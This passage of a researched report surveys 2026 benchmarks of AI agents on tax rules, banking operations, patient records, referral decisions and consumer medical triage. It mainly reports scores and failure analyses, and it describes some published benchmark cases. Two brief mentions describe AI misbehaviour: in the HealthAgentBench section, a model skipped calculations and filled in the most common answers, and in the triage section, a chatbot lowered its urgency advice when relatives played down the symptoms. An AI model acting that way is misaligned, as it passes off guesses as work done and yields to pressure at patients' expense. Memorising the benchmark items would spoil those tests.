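RuleTrek tests these skills separately, with 240 cases in six fields that include tax, procurement and database administration. Agents get a folder of case files and, depending on the setting, must identify the rules that apply, apply rules they are given, or do both. In October 2026, GPT-6.1-Sol had the best average of eleven models in all three settings, with 62.5% for identifying rules, 60.4% for applying them and 55.3% for doing both. In the last two settings, a wrong answer scores zero and a right answer loses points for poor reasoning, so the share of right answers is somewhat higher than those two scores.

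Yuan and colleagues also sorted GPT-6.1-Sol's failures on the whole job by the first decisive error. In 54.9% of them, that error was choosing the wrong set of rules despite having the relevant evidence.

The best models scored about 86% on tax, but no model exceeded 27% on procurement or database administration. Across all fields, the models' average score fell from 76.5% on cases with at most three rules to 23.6% on cases with fourteen or more. But the tax cases average twelve rules, well above the average for procurement, so the number of rules can't fully explain the differences between fields. Models may also do better on tax because their training data probably included much more about US income tax than about any one company's purchasing rules.

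In corporate tax research, agents are also better at calculating than at choosing which rules apply. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, updated on 4 September 2026, has 193 questions like those a large company's tax department has to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best overall score, 77.6% with partial credit, but its all-pass rate was 49.2%. The top score was 88.0% on calculations, the easiest category, but only 71.1% on audits, penalties and appeals, where agents often have to determine which rules and rulings apply.

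One published question compares how New York and California treat a tax credit that a business passes on to its partners. If the credit exceeds a partner's tax, New York refunds the difference, while California only lets the partner carry it forward for up to five years. Twelve of 18 models scored zero. Eleven of those, including models from different companies, failed on the same essential point, the treatment of a New York partner who receives credits from more than one business.

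### Whole tax returns

*TaxCalcBench* (2025) takes its cases from the tests that Column Tax, a tax software company, uses on its calculation engine. A model gets all the taxpayer's details and must work out the return. A program then compares the result with the correct amounts line by line. The main score counts only fully correct returns, because that is what the US tax authority, the IRS, expects.

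Han and colleagues tested newer models on returns for tax year 2025. Without web access, GPT-6 got 38% of the returns completely right, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each got 40%. With web search, GPT-6 got 66%, Opus 5.5 got 64% and Fable 5.1 got 48%. Many of the errors were therefore probably caused by missing or misremembered details of the 2025 rules. A return contains many amounts, and even with search these models got only 84% to 89% of them right.

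TaxCalcBench supplies every fact at the outset, whereas *TaxLab*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, requires the agent to ask for some of them, as an accountant would. It has 55 invented taxpayers whose returns cover 63 tax issues. The agent starts with some of the facts, a collection of IRS guidance and an empty workbook. It must get the rest by asking specific questions of a simulated taxpayer, who answers only what it asks. In results available by November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 got every checked field right in 64.0% of cases, the highest share of nine models. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of returns with the correct final outcome, at 81.8%.

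The strongest models' remaining errors on TaxLab are concentrated in a few issues. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental expenses is 5.2 times its average. A firm could send returns with large medical bills to a person and let the agent prepare the others, though some errors would remain.

Models score higher on tests with separate questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reports scores between 60% and 90% in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. Those figures date from early 2026, so the mortgage result is older than the TaxLab scores. One of the survey's tax tests, Vals AI's *TaxEval*, has a later result from 1 September 2026, when Muse Spark 1.2 led with 80.4%. Vals AI has since retired the test as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the leading models well, but about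 a fifth of Muse Spark's answers were still wrong by the test's standard.

### Banking and office procedures

Shi and colleagues built the τ³-Banking benchmark at Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents. It tests decisions that take effect at once. Its fictional bank has 698 documents of product details and internal procedures, and the average task requires nine or ten tool calls and information from about 19 documents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent passes only if the bank's database ends up in exactly the right state. Annotators checked 194 conversations and found only four in which the simulated customer made an error that could spoil the task.

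In one task, a customer wants to dispute a charge and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects credit limit increases while a dispute is pending, so the agent needs to handle the increase first. Many agents handle the requests in the order the customer makes them.

When Shi and colleagues released the test in March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 25.5%. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026) later reported 37.4% for GPT-5.5. By 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* showed Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. Those three are effectively tied, because the test has just 97 tasks. The best score has doubled in nine months, but the leading agents still leave the database in the wrong state about half the time.

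As on ShellBench, many of the failures recur when the same task is attempted again. GPT-5.5 completed the same task four times in a row 20.6% of the time, compared with the 2% expected if attempts were independent.

Better search alone wouldn't have fixed this. When Shi and colleagues gave the March models exactly the documents each task required, the best score was only 39.7%, from Claude Opus 4.5. They then had language models sort the failures by type. About 23% involved poor searches or unwarranted assumptions about a vague request, and 14.5% involved products whose terms affect one another. Another 5% came from doing things in the wrong order and 4% from believing the customer. These categories cover less than half of the failures.

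Office work has similar rules. *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,150 tasks in simulated company systems, such as customer service, personnel and IT support. Under one rule, an agent that attaches a help article to a customer's case must label it "suggested" if an automatic search found it, "resolution" if it proved useful after the case was resolved, and "applied" otherwise. In a published example, the agent found the article by automatic search but labelled it "resolution".

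The best overall score in that study was 37.4%, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the best on IT support was 28.5%. Some tasks were impossible or against policy, and even the best model refused only 53.9% of them without leaving unwanted changes. These results date from March 2026, and newer models have replaced the ones in the study several times over, so they are weak evidence of current failure rates. The agents had more trouble working out what to do than operating the software. Step-by-step plans written by experts raised scores by 14 to 35 percentage points, while adding irrelevant tools made almost no difference, and this pattern may hold for longer than the scores.

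Faults in the tests cause some of the recorded failures. In EnterpriseOps-Gym, one policy requires the agent to record who opened an incident, but the software had no field for it, so an agent that followed the policy couldn't create the incident. *Learning by Doing* (2026) repaired that defect and left out 24 of the 649 public tasks because of known faults. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found that the scoring program for an older tax test in the LegalBench collection deletes decimal points before it reads an answer. The program also rejects every answer in the four of 96 cases where the correct tax is zero. Faults on this scale can't explain a failure rate of 50%, but they would hide the difference between an agent that is right 96% of the time and one that is always right.

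### Writing the rules as code

The main remedy is to have a rules engine calculate each case, instead of asking the model to do it from the text. A rules engine is ordinary software that applies coded rules to a set of facts and gives the same result every time. The idea is old, and *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) traces AI for legal reasoning back to expert systems for tax law in the 1970s. Commercial tax software works this way, which is why TaxCalcBench sets its baseline at 100%. An agent can collect the facts, pass them to the engine and explain the result.

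Building a tax engine by hand is expensive. The IRS spent $16 million and more than two years on Direct File, its free filing system. Han and colleagues therefore had language models write the code. For each cell of a tax form, the model writes a small function based on the official instructions. The system then runs the program on sample returns with known values in every cell, the model rewrites any function that gives a wrong value, and the cycle repeats. The researchers then freeze the program and test it on TaxCalcBench returns not used in its development.

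The table shows the share of 2025 returns that were completely correct. "General debugging" means the model revised its program using the test results, without the cell-by-cell guidance.

| Model | Calculates directly | With web search | Code, first draft | Code, general debugging | Code, cell-by-cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
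| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |

The columns may not cover the same returns. Han and colleagues describe a test set of 51, but the 2025 percentages are consistent with 50 returns for direct calculation and 40 for code. Even if GPT-6's program had failed on eleven missing returns, it would have got 78% right, still more than it got with web search. So the gain is real, though its exact size is uncertain.

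Debugging doesn't always help. On the 2024 forms, GPT-6's first draft got every return right, but the version produced by general debugging got only 86.3% right. An error in code, unlike one in an individual calculation, also affects every return that relies on the faulty line. GPT-5.5 miswrote the line for the refund in the 2024 program, and every return with a refund came out wrong. Such an error can affect thousands of people before anyone notices, but a single correction then fixes all their returns.

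Exceptions remain the weak point because each one is a branch in the program that runs only when its condition holds. The 51 test returns exercised 98.6% of the cells in the 2024 program but only 73.1% of the branches, so a perfect score doesn't show whether the other 26.9% are correct.

To look beyond the test returns, Han and colleagues sampled 50 cells from Claude Opus 5.5's code and had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, try to prove that each one matched the reference program for all inputs. It succeeded for 43 and found inputs that gave different results for the other seven. Six of the mismatches came from errors in Opus 5.5's code. The seventh came from an error in the reference program, which used $400,000 for certain widowed taxpayers where the instructions specify $200,000.

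### What the code still needs

The rules for the invented housing allowance fit in two lines:

countable savings = savings − injury money received within the last 24 months

allowance = $0 if countable savings exceed $10,000; otherwise rent − 30% of income

A program with these lines will always apply the exemption, but someone has to choose the July 2026 version of the rule and enter $6,000 as the injury money. If the agent enters zero, the program will reject the tenant every time.

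Rules written as code can help identify missing facts, since a program has to list its inputs. Each of the 3,142 rules behind TaxLab lists the facts it depends on, and an accountant checked every rule against its official source. An agent could go through such a list and ask for any missing facts.

Deciding whether a fact fits the category in a rule is harder. If the tenant's $6,000 came from a settlement for both an injury and lost wages, somebody must decide how much of it counts as injury compensation. Calculation can't settle that, so an agent should escalate the question to a qualified person. Han and colleagues chose tax forms partly because officials write them for ordinary taxpayers, so the forms need much less interpretation than statutes do. The 100% score therefore comes from a part of tax law where people had already done most of the interpreting.

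## Clinical judgement from patient records

A patient's record builds up over years from test results, prescriptions and many people's notes, and a doctor has to work out which of them matter today. AI agents tested on this work in 2026 usually found the right documents and seldom invented anything. They more often left out a dose, an earlier admission or an order, and they were poor at recognising which patients needed a specialist. But when the facts have already been gathered and a doctor acts on the advice, AI often does as well as doctors or better.

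### From the record to the order

A clinical agent has to retrieve the record, weigh the findings, choose an action, place the order in the hospital's computer system and write a note explaining it. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested this whole sequence with 100 tasks based on electronic consultations at Stanford. In these consultations, a primary care doctor sends a specialist a written question, and the specialist reads the patient's record and replies with advice.

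Each task gives the agent a role, a date, a patient and a list of things to deliver. It also comes with its own records server, which the researchers loaded with a real patient's record after removing identifying details and shifting some of the values. Nine of the agent's 14 tools search parts of the record, such as lab results, medicines or notes. Four create prescriptions, other orders, appointments or messages, and one saves a file. A task takes 27 tool calls on average.

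Eleven physicians reviewed the tasks, which cover 21 specialties and contain 670 checkpoints. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. For some checkpoints, a program searches the server for the correct action, for example a prescription with the right drug and dose. For others, a program calculates a value from the record, such as a stroke risk score, and compares it with the value in the agent's note. An AI judge grades the reasoning and documentation, though such judges can miss an unsafe order.

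In May 2026 results, GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of the tasks on a single attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 31.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 29.3%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all three models. The tasks average 6.7 checkpoints each, so an agent with an independent 89% chance of passing each checkpoint would complete about 46% of the tasks.

GPT-5.5 succeeded three times in a row on 28% of the tasks, compared with the 10% expected if attempts were independent. The published averages fit a split of 28 tasks that it completed every time, 34 that it completed once or twice, and 38 that it never completed. (Liu and colleagues put the chance of at least one success in three at 57.4%, below the 62% this split implies, apparently because their formula gives only partial credit for a task completed once or twice.)

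### A drug for the wrong disease

In one of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 read the right documents but still produced a dangerous plan. The patient is a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands don't make enough cortisol, a hormone that helps the body cope with illness and maintain blood pressure. She takes 15 mg of hydrocortisone a day to replace it. She has written to the clinic about fatigue, poor appetite, unstable blood pressure and a fast pulse. The agent, acting as her endocrinologist, must decide whether her dose is high enough and write a plan.

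The right plan depends on which form of the condition she has. In the primary form, Addison's disease, the adrenal glands no longer work properly. Besides too little cortisol, they usually make too little aldosterone, a hormone that controls salt and water, so patients often need a second drug called fludrocortisone. In the secondary form, the adrenal glands are healthy, but the pituitary gland no longer sends them the signal to make cortisol. Aldosterone depends mainly on a different signal, so the glands keep making it and patients don't need fludrocortisone. Taking it anyway can raise blood pressure, lower potassium and overload the body with fluid.

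Her list of diagnoses didn't settle the question, because the code was for unspecified adrenal insufficiency. The agent searched for more specific codes and found none. It then opened a telephone note from 2 June 2022 in which a clinician described her "known secondary adrenal insufficiency", found in 2019 and attributed to long-term steroid eye drops and opioid use. The agent called the note "very informative" and kept searching.

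After 44 tool calls, the agent saved a plan based on the primary form, Addison's disease. It cited a high level of renin (a substance that rises when the body lacks aldosterone), sodium near the bottom of the normal range, potassium near the top, and an underactive thyroid that might point to an autoimmune disease. These are reasonable signs of Addison's. But the patient's aldosterone level was 37.0 ng/dL, which isn't low, and she was taking valsartan, a blood pressure drug that tends to raise renin. The agent recommended starting fludrocortisone even though she already had high blood pressure.

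The agent passed two of the six checkpoints that the PhysicianBench website lists for this task. Liu and colleagues found failures in retrieval, reasoning, action and documentation, so the agent must have passed the checkpoints for the new hydrocortisone dose and the instructions in case the patient didn't improve. It had raised the dose to 20 mg a day, within the usual range of 15 to 25 mg. It had mentioned a referral to a cardiologist if her blood pressure remained poorly controlled after four to six weeks, but the checkpoint required an actual order.

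As with the letter refusing the housing allowance, checking the plan's figures would not reveal the error, because the renin, sodium and potassium values all match the record. A doctor would have to know the patient or open the same telephone note to catch it.

### Four kinds of error

Liu and colleagues sorted the failed checkpoints by the kind of work each one tests.

| Kind of checkpoint | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average of 12 models |
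|---|---|---|---|
| Data retrieval | 10.0% | 10.0% | 12.4% |
| Clinical reasoning | 42.5% | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| Action execution | 19.4% | 17.4% | 18.8% |
| Documentation | 28.1% | 22.2% | 18.4% |

These are shares of the failures, so they depend partly on how many checkpoints of each kind the tasks contain. One early mistake can also count in several rows, as the adrenal diagnosis did. The table therefore can't show that agents are worse at reasoning than at placing orders.

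In a closer comparison of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both models rarely reached outright wrong conclusions like the one in the adrenal case. In most reasoning failures, the agent understood the problem but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. The typical action failure was an order that the agent described in its note but never placed. This could do more harm in a hospital than forgetting the order entirely, because a colleague who reads the note will assume the test has been ordered.

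GPT-5.5 did better mainly because it was more thorough. It made 42 tool calls per task, compared with 25 for Claude Opus 4.6, and it more often reported the exact values in the record. Opus 4.6 sometimes contradicted the record, and in one case said that a patient was not taking a stomach acid drug that was on the medication list.

The harness can provide part of that thoroughness. Tang and Wang (2026), in *MedHarnessBench*, ran eight models on PhysicianBench and two other sets of medical tasks, with and without a harness that tracks the evidence gathered so far and checks that orders have taken effect. Scores rose with the harness in 19 of the 24 combinations of model and task set. On PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 rose from 38% to 45%. The gain had been much larger on a sample of 20 of those tasks, where the score rose from 31% to 72% with the same harness.

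Tang and Wang's 38% is for GPT-5.5 without the medical harness. Liu and colleagues had reported 57.4% on the same measure. Differences in how the two teams ran the same model on the same tasks evidently affected the score more than the harness did. Either figure is therefore a rough guide to how a hospital's own system would perform.

### Facts scattered across years of notes

A PhysicianBench task specifies the problem, which makes the agent's search easier. When a patient arrives at a hospital, doctors often ask broader questions, such as which treatments have already failed. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) introduces BRIE, a test built from such questions.

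The researchers started with 68 Stanford patients, who had 63,878 notes in total and a median of 400 each. A language model extracted facts from the notes written before a hospital admission. It then used the admission note to infer what the doctor would have wanted to know, and wrote questions with answers drawn only from the earlier notes. Two physicians reviewed each of the 675 questions, and the researchers kept 508.

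The main measure is fact recall, the share of facts in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. Of nine models, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 78%, when given as many recent notes as it could take in. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 73% and GPT-5.4 72%. Invented facts were far less common than missing ones. In a sample of 50 questions, 99.2% of the facts in the models' answers agreed with the record.

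Recall fell when the facts were scattered. About half the questions could be answered from one source, while 232 required combining information from different visits. Recall on those 232 was 12 percentage points lower when models received the recent notes, and 20 points lower when they searched for notes as agents. An agent asked about one scan can stop once it finds the scan, but an agent asked about the course of a disease may find two admissions and have no way to tell from that list that there were four.

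Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked about previous attacks of pancreatitis in a patient who came in with upper abdominal pain. It found the episodes of December 2020 and May 2022 but left out admissions in June and August 2022, when the usual blood marker had been normal. A doctor who knew about only the first two episodes might rule out pancreatitis because of a normal result.

BRIE probably overstates how much the missing facts matter. It weights every fact equally, and many questions have more than one reasonable interpretation. When Cahoon and colleagues scored each answer against the valid interpretation that suited it best, recall rose by 12 points on average, but the models still left facts out. The agents had only a keyword search, and Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote and answered the questions, which could have favoured it.

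Training can fix some retrieval errors. In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to use a hospital records server, rewarding it only for correct answers. It scored 77% on a test of record questions, compared with about 50% for o4-mini, a larger and now outdated model. However, hospitals store the same fact in different places, and the model had learned how one server organises its records, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

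Newer models have also improved. The October 2026 results of *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cover six agents that had one attempt at each of 75 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57.3%, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each completed 50.7%. Opus 5.5 completed all six tasks that asked specific questions about patient records, including one that combined 51 questions. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, had answered 48 of those 51 questions correctly in smaller batches but only 27 when given them all at once. It skipped 24 calculations and filled in the most common answers from the examples it had been given.

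The same benchmark has harder record tasks, in which the researchers planted errors such as impossible measurements and conflicting entries, and the agent had to find them without knowing what they were. The data across these tasks ran to more than 800,000 rows. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, completing four of the eight tasks. By late 2026, the best agents could answer precise questions about a record very well, but they still often missed things when they had to decide for themselves what to look for.

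### When not to treat

After understanding a case, a general practitioner (GP) must still decide whether to treat the patient or refer them to a specialist. *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on this decision, using GP records that two senior physicians had checked. The agent has at most ten turns, in which it can ask questions, examine the patient, order tests, make a diagnosis, treat or refer. GPT-4o-mini plays the patient, who may be impatient, confused or forgetful. Of the 485 test cases, 284 were suitable for GP treatment and 201 needed a referral.

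The table shows five of the models, all from the first half of 2026.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Referrals missed | GP cases not treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.0% | 67.2% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.8% | 47.8% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.1% | 51.2% | 38.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.7% | 77.1% | 13.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56.7% | 40.3% | 71.8% |

Claude Opus 4.7 had the best diagnostic accuracy of the 16 models, but it failed to refer two thirds of the patients who needed a referral. GPT-5.4 missed more than half of these patients, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed slightly less than half. Kimi K2.6 missed fewer, but mostly because it referred so many people.

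The two error columns together show that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 could barely distinguish the patients who needed a specialist from those who didn't. If an agent referred 30% of cases at random, it would miss 70% of the necessary referrals and wrongly refer 30% of the other patients. These two error rates would add up to 100% whatever share it referred. They add up to 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 90% for GPT-5.4. An agent that treated every patient would have chosen correctly in 58.6% of the cases, more often than any model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did so in 60.2%.

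Diagnosing well doesn't guarantee good referrals, because the two decisions depend on different things. A diagnosis is a judgement about which disease is most likely. A referral also depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Let p be the probability that a patient has a serious disease, H the harm of keeping such a patient at the practice, and C the cost of an unnecessary referral. Referring is the better choice when

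p × H > (1 − p) × C

If missing the disease is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the GP should refer whenever the probability of disease is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. An agent that is 95% sure of haemorrhoids may well be right, but it should still refer the patient if the other 5% is the chance of cancer.

A patient may need a referral even when the diagnosis is certain. In one published case, a patient had blood in the stool and the examination found an irregular mass in the rectum. The small model Qwen2.5-7B correctly diagnosed rectal cancer but then treated it at the GP practice instead of referring the patient.

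If missed referrals only lowered an agent's score, it could make up for them with correct diagnoses of other patients. Chen and colleagues therefore define the goal as the best possible diagnosis and treatment while keeping safety failures below a set limit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a method that raises the penalty for safety failures while the agent exceeds its limits. The share of referrals it missed fell from 89.6% to 82.1%. That is still very poor, but results from such a small model are weak evidence of what the same training would do for a leading one.

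Some of the apparent failure may come from the test. Practices differ in what they can treat, and the correct answers reflect one network's referral habits. An agent that doesn't know what a practice can treat has to guess, as a newly arrived doctor would. This could explain errors in borderline cases, but not in a clear case such as a rectal tumour.

Chen and colleagues also found that diagnostic accuracy fell by up to 21 percentage points as the number of available actions grew from two to six. They attribute the fall to the complexity of the choice, because when they removed an action, they gave the agent the information from that action at the start. But an agent that has to ask for a fact may never get it, particularly from a confused patient, so some of the fall probably comes from missing information.

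### Doctors and AI on the same cases

Like Harvey's legal benchmark, these tests have no human scores for comparison. When researchers have compared doctors and AI directly, AI has often performed better.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used electronic consultations from Stanford, the same kind of case as in PhysicianBench. The written case supplies the facts, and the model or doctor only has to recommend what to do. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases by how much good or harm each would do. In a randomised study, 101 generalist physicians then each wrote plans for six cases. They had conventional resources without AI for two cases, could chat with GPT-5.4 for two, and could use anything they liked for the other two.

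Physicians scored modestly higher with AI than without it, but still lower than leading models working alone. When they used the AI, they exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it and often left its good recommendations out of their plans. Adding all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians or GPT-5.4 achieved. The physicians evidently knew things that the model had missed, so the result supports working together more than replacing either one.

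The same benchmark measured how often AI advice could cause severe harm if someone followed it exactly. In tests from mid-2026, this happened in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, while doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37%. Tools that look up medical references before answering had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which fits the results from BRIE and PhysicianBench. However, the grading was strict and could count advice as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor may not expect a consultant to spell out.

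A second model can catch some of these errors, even though models share some blind spots. Wu and colleagues got better results when models from different companies reviewed one another's advice than when a model reviewed its own, as long as a strong model did the final review.

AI has also done well in emergency medicine. epocrates, a medical reference service, describes a study in which physicians judged diagnoses for 76 emergency department cases without knowing whether a physician or an AI model had made them. At triage, when the least information is available, the AI model identified the correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for the two attending physicians. On written cases about how to manage a patient, the model scored a median of 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources and 41% for physicians using GPT-4, an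 older model. The researchers caution that they tested only reasoning from text and call for trials with patients.

These results are compatible with agents' low scores. In the comparisons with doctors, somebody had already examined the patient or written up the case, and the model only had to give advice. An agent in PhysicianBench has to find the facts, enter the order into the system and get every step right.

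The strongest evidence from real patients concerns a much narrower kind of AI, which helps radiologists read mammograms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to the cancer news site ecancer.

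An AI that reads mammograms is not an agent, because it only judges whether one standard kind of image shows signs of cancer. It doesn't choose which records to open or place orders, and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back. General agents are much less reliable with medical images. On HealthAgentBench, the best ones completed nine of ten tasks that involved finding tumour tissue on microscope slides, but only three of ten with CT scans and two of ten with MRI scans. A trial of agents as informative as the Swedish one would have to let an agent search records and propose orders for some patients and not for others, then compare the two groups' outcomes.

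## Advising clients and patients who leave out facts

When someone asks an AI system for advice directly, many of the facts are only in that person's head, whereas a medical record, however disordered, contains most of them. The person may not know which facts matter, may misremember some, and may already want a particular answer. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes a client who allegedly turned to AI after her lawyer told her that a release she had signed prevented her from reopening a settled claim. To advise such people well, an agent has to ask questions, check the answers, refuse to help with harmful plans, and sometimes refer them elsewhere.

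### What an exam question leaves out

A model that answers an exam question correctly can reason from the facts it was given, but it might never have asked for them. In medicine, asking is a large part of the job. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and an interview matched the one they finally accepted.

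Hua and colleagues wrote four cases that begin earlier, with a short, misspelled message from the patient. In one, the patient is throwing up and suspects food poisoning. Later messages reveal that the patient has diabetes, has skipped an insulin injection and is breathing strangely. These are signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic.

The researchers ran the cases in July 2026 on three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Nine of the twelve first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the first replies to the vomiting patient included a question about long-term illnesses or medicines. Once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin, all three models identified the danger and advised urgent care, so the problem was the missing questions rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

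A model can fail in this way and still get a high accuracy score. Suppose 1,000 people send the same first message, and home care is right for all except the ten who take insulin. A model that always recommends home care would be 99% accurate while giving the wrong advice to all ten people in danger.

When the models were told to ask questions before giving advice, none of their twelve first replies gave home-care advice too early, but they could still miss important facts. Hua and colleagues then used a simulated patient who revealed medical facts only when asked. The patient's diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. This may be partly because the summary of the instruction lists age, location, severity, timing and danger signs as things to ask about, but not existing illnesses. In a case of calf pain, the long car ride that pointed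 to a blood clot came up in all six conversations.

The study ran each of its four cases once per model and condition, so it shows how the failure happens but not how often. The models' final advice was usually cautious.

### The Oxford study

The best evidence on what people do with a model's advice comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults led by researchers at Oxford. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

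Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each consulted one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the fourth could use any method they would normally use at home, usually an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 responses.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. People without an assigned model did no worse at choosing an action and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those using the models.

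The three models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, well below their rate without participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In only seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The participants had received the facts in writing, so the difficulty was knowing which ones to give the model.

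Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions, and named a relevant condition only about half as often as the models had mentioned one. The models typically suggested two possible conditions per conversation, and only 34% of all their suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking at random from the suggestions. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

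Bean and colleagues collected these data between August and October 2024, using models that are now outdated. No one seems to have published a repeat of the study with members of the public and late-2026 models, so the current size of the gap is unknown. Newer models do better on medical tests, but that alone wouldn't close the gap, because the 2024 models could already answer most of the questions correctly. In the study by Wu and colleagues, physicians who worked with GPT-5.4 also scored lower than leading models alone. A better model could narrow the gap by asking for the missing symptoms and giving one clear recommendation instead of a list.

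Other evidence suggests that patients can benefit from AI advice. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment...*, summarises research on a symptom-assessment platform. Patients who used it were less uncertain afterwards and used health services more appropriately. Such platforms usually ask the user a series of questions, so they depend less on a good first message than an open chat does.

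### Triage by consumer chatbots

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently to seek care, on 60 written cases. Each case had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and gender and whether friends or family played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health understated the urgency in 52% of its responses to emergencies. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but sent people to a doctor in nearly 65% of cases where home care would have been enough, according to Medical Economics.

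The 52% figure comes from only four of the 60 cases, two about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, as Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. Each case had 16 versions, and 33 of the 64 responses recommended too little urgency. Of those 33, 28 concerned asthma, so ChatGPT Health underestimated the asthma emergencies 88% of the time and the diabetic ones 16% of the time. The doctor who audited the replication didn't agree that the asthma patients necessarily needed an emergency department.

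The original test also required the chatbot to answer with one of four letters and banned it from asking questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same four cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, changing the wording of the cases and the form of the answer.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Too little urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 16.7% |
| Patient's own style | One letter | 20.8% |
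| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 50.0% |

In the last row, the AI judges classed every failure as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but much of the advice was more urgent than that. For the diabetic patient without test results, the typical answer was to check blood sugar and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the values were high or the patient couldn't check them. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers made the urgency depend on something the patient still had to check or report. A doctor on the phone might well give the same advice but would then hear the patient's reply, whereas the test ended after one message.

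The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots mishandle emergencies. Conditional advice may still be unsafe, because it works only if patients read to the end and can check the conditions it depends on. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested the models without the product built around them.

The criticism applies less to another of the original findings. When friends or family played down the symptoms in borderline cases, the odds that ChatGPT Health would change its recommendation rose almost twelvefold, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. The size of the effect is uncertain (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), but both versions of each case used the same answer format, so the format alone can't explain the difference. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a later benchmark, found a similar weakness in even strong models, which changed their triage advice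 when medically irrelevant details of the patient's text changed.

### Patients who only ask for an appointment

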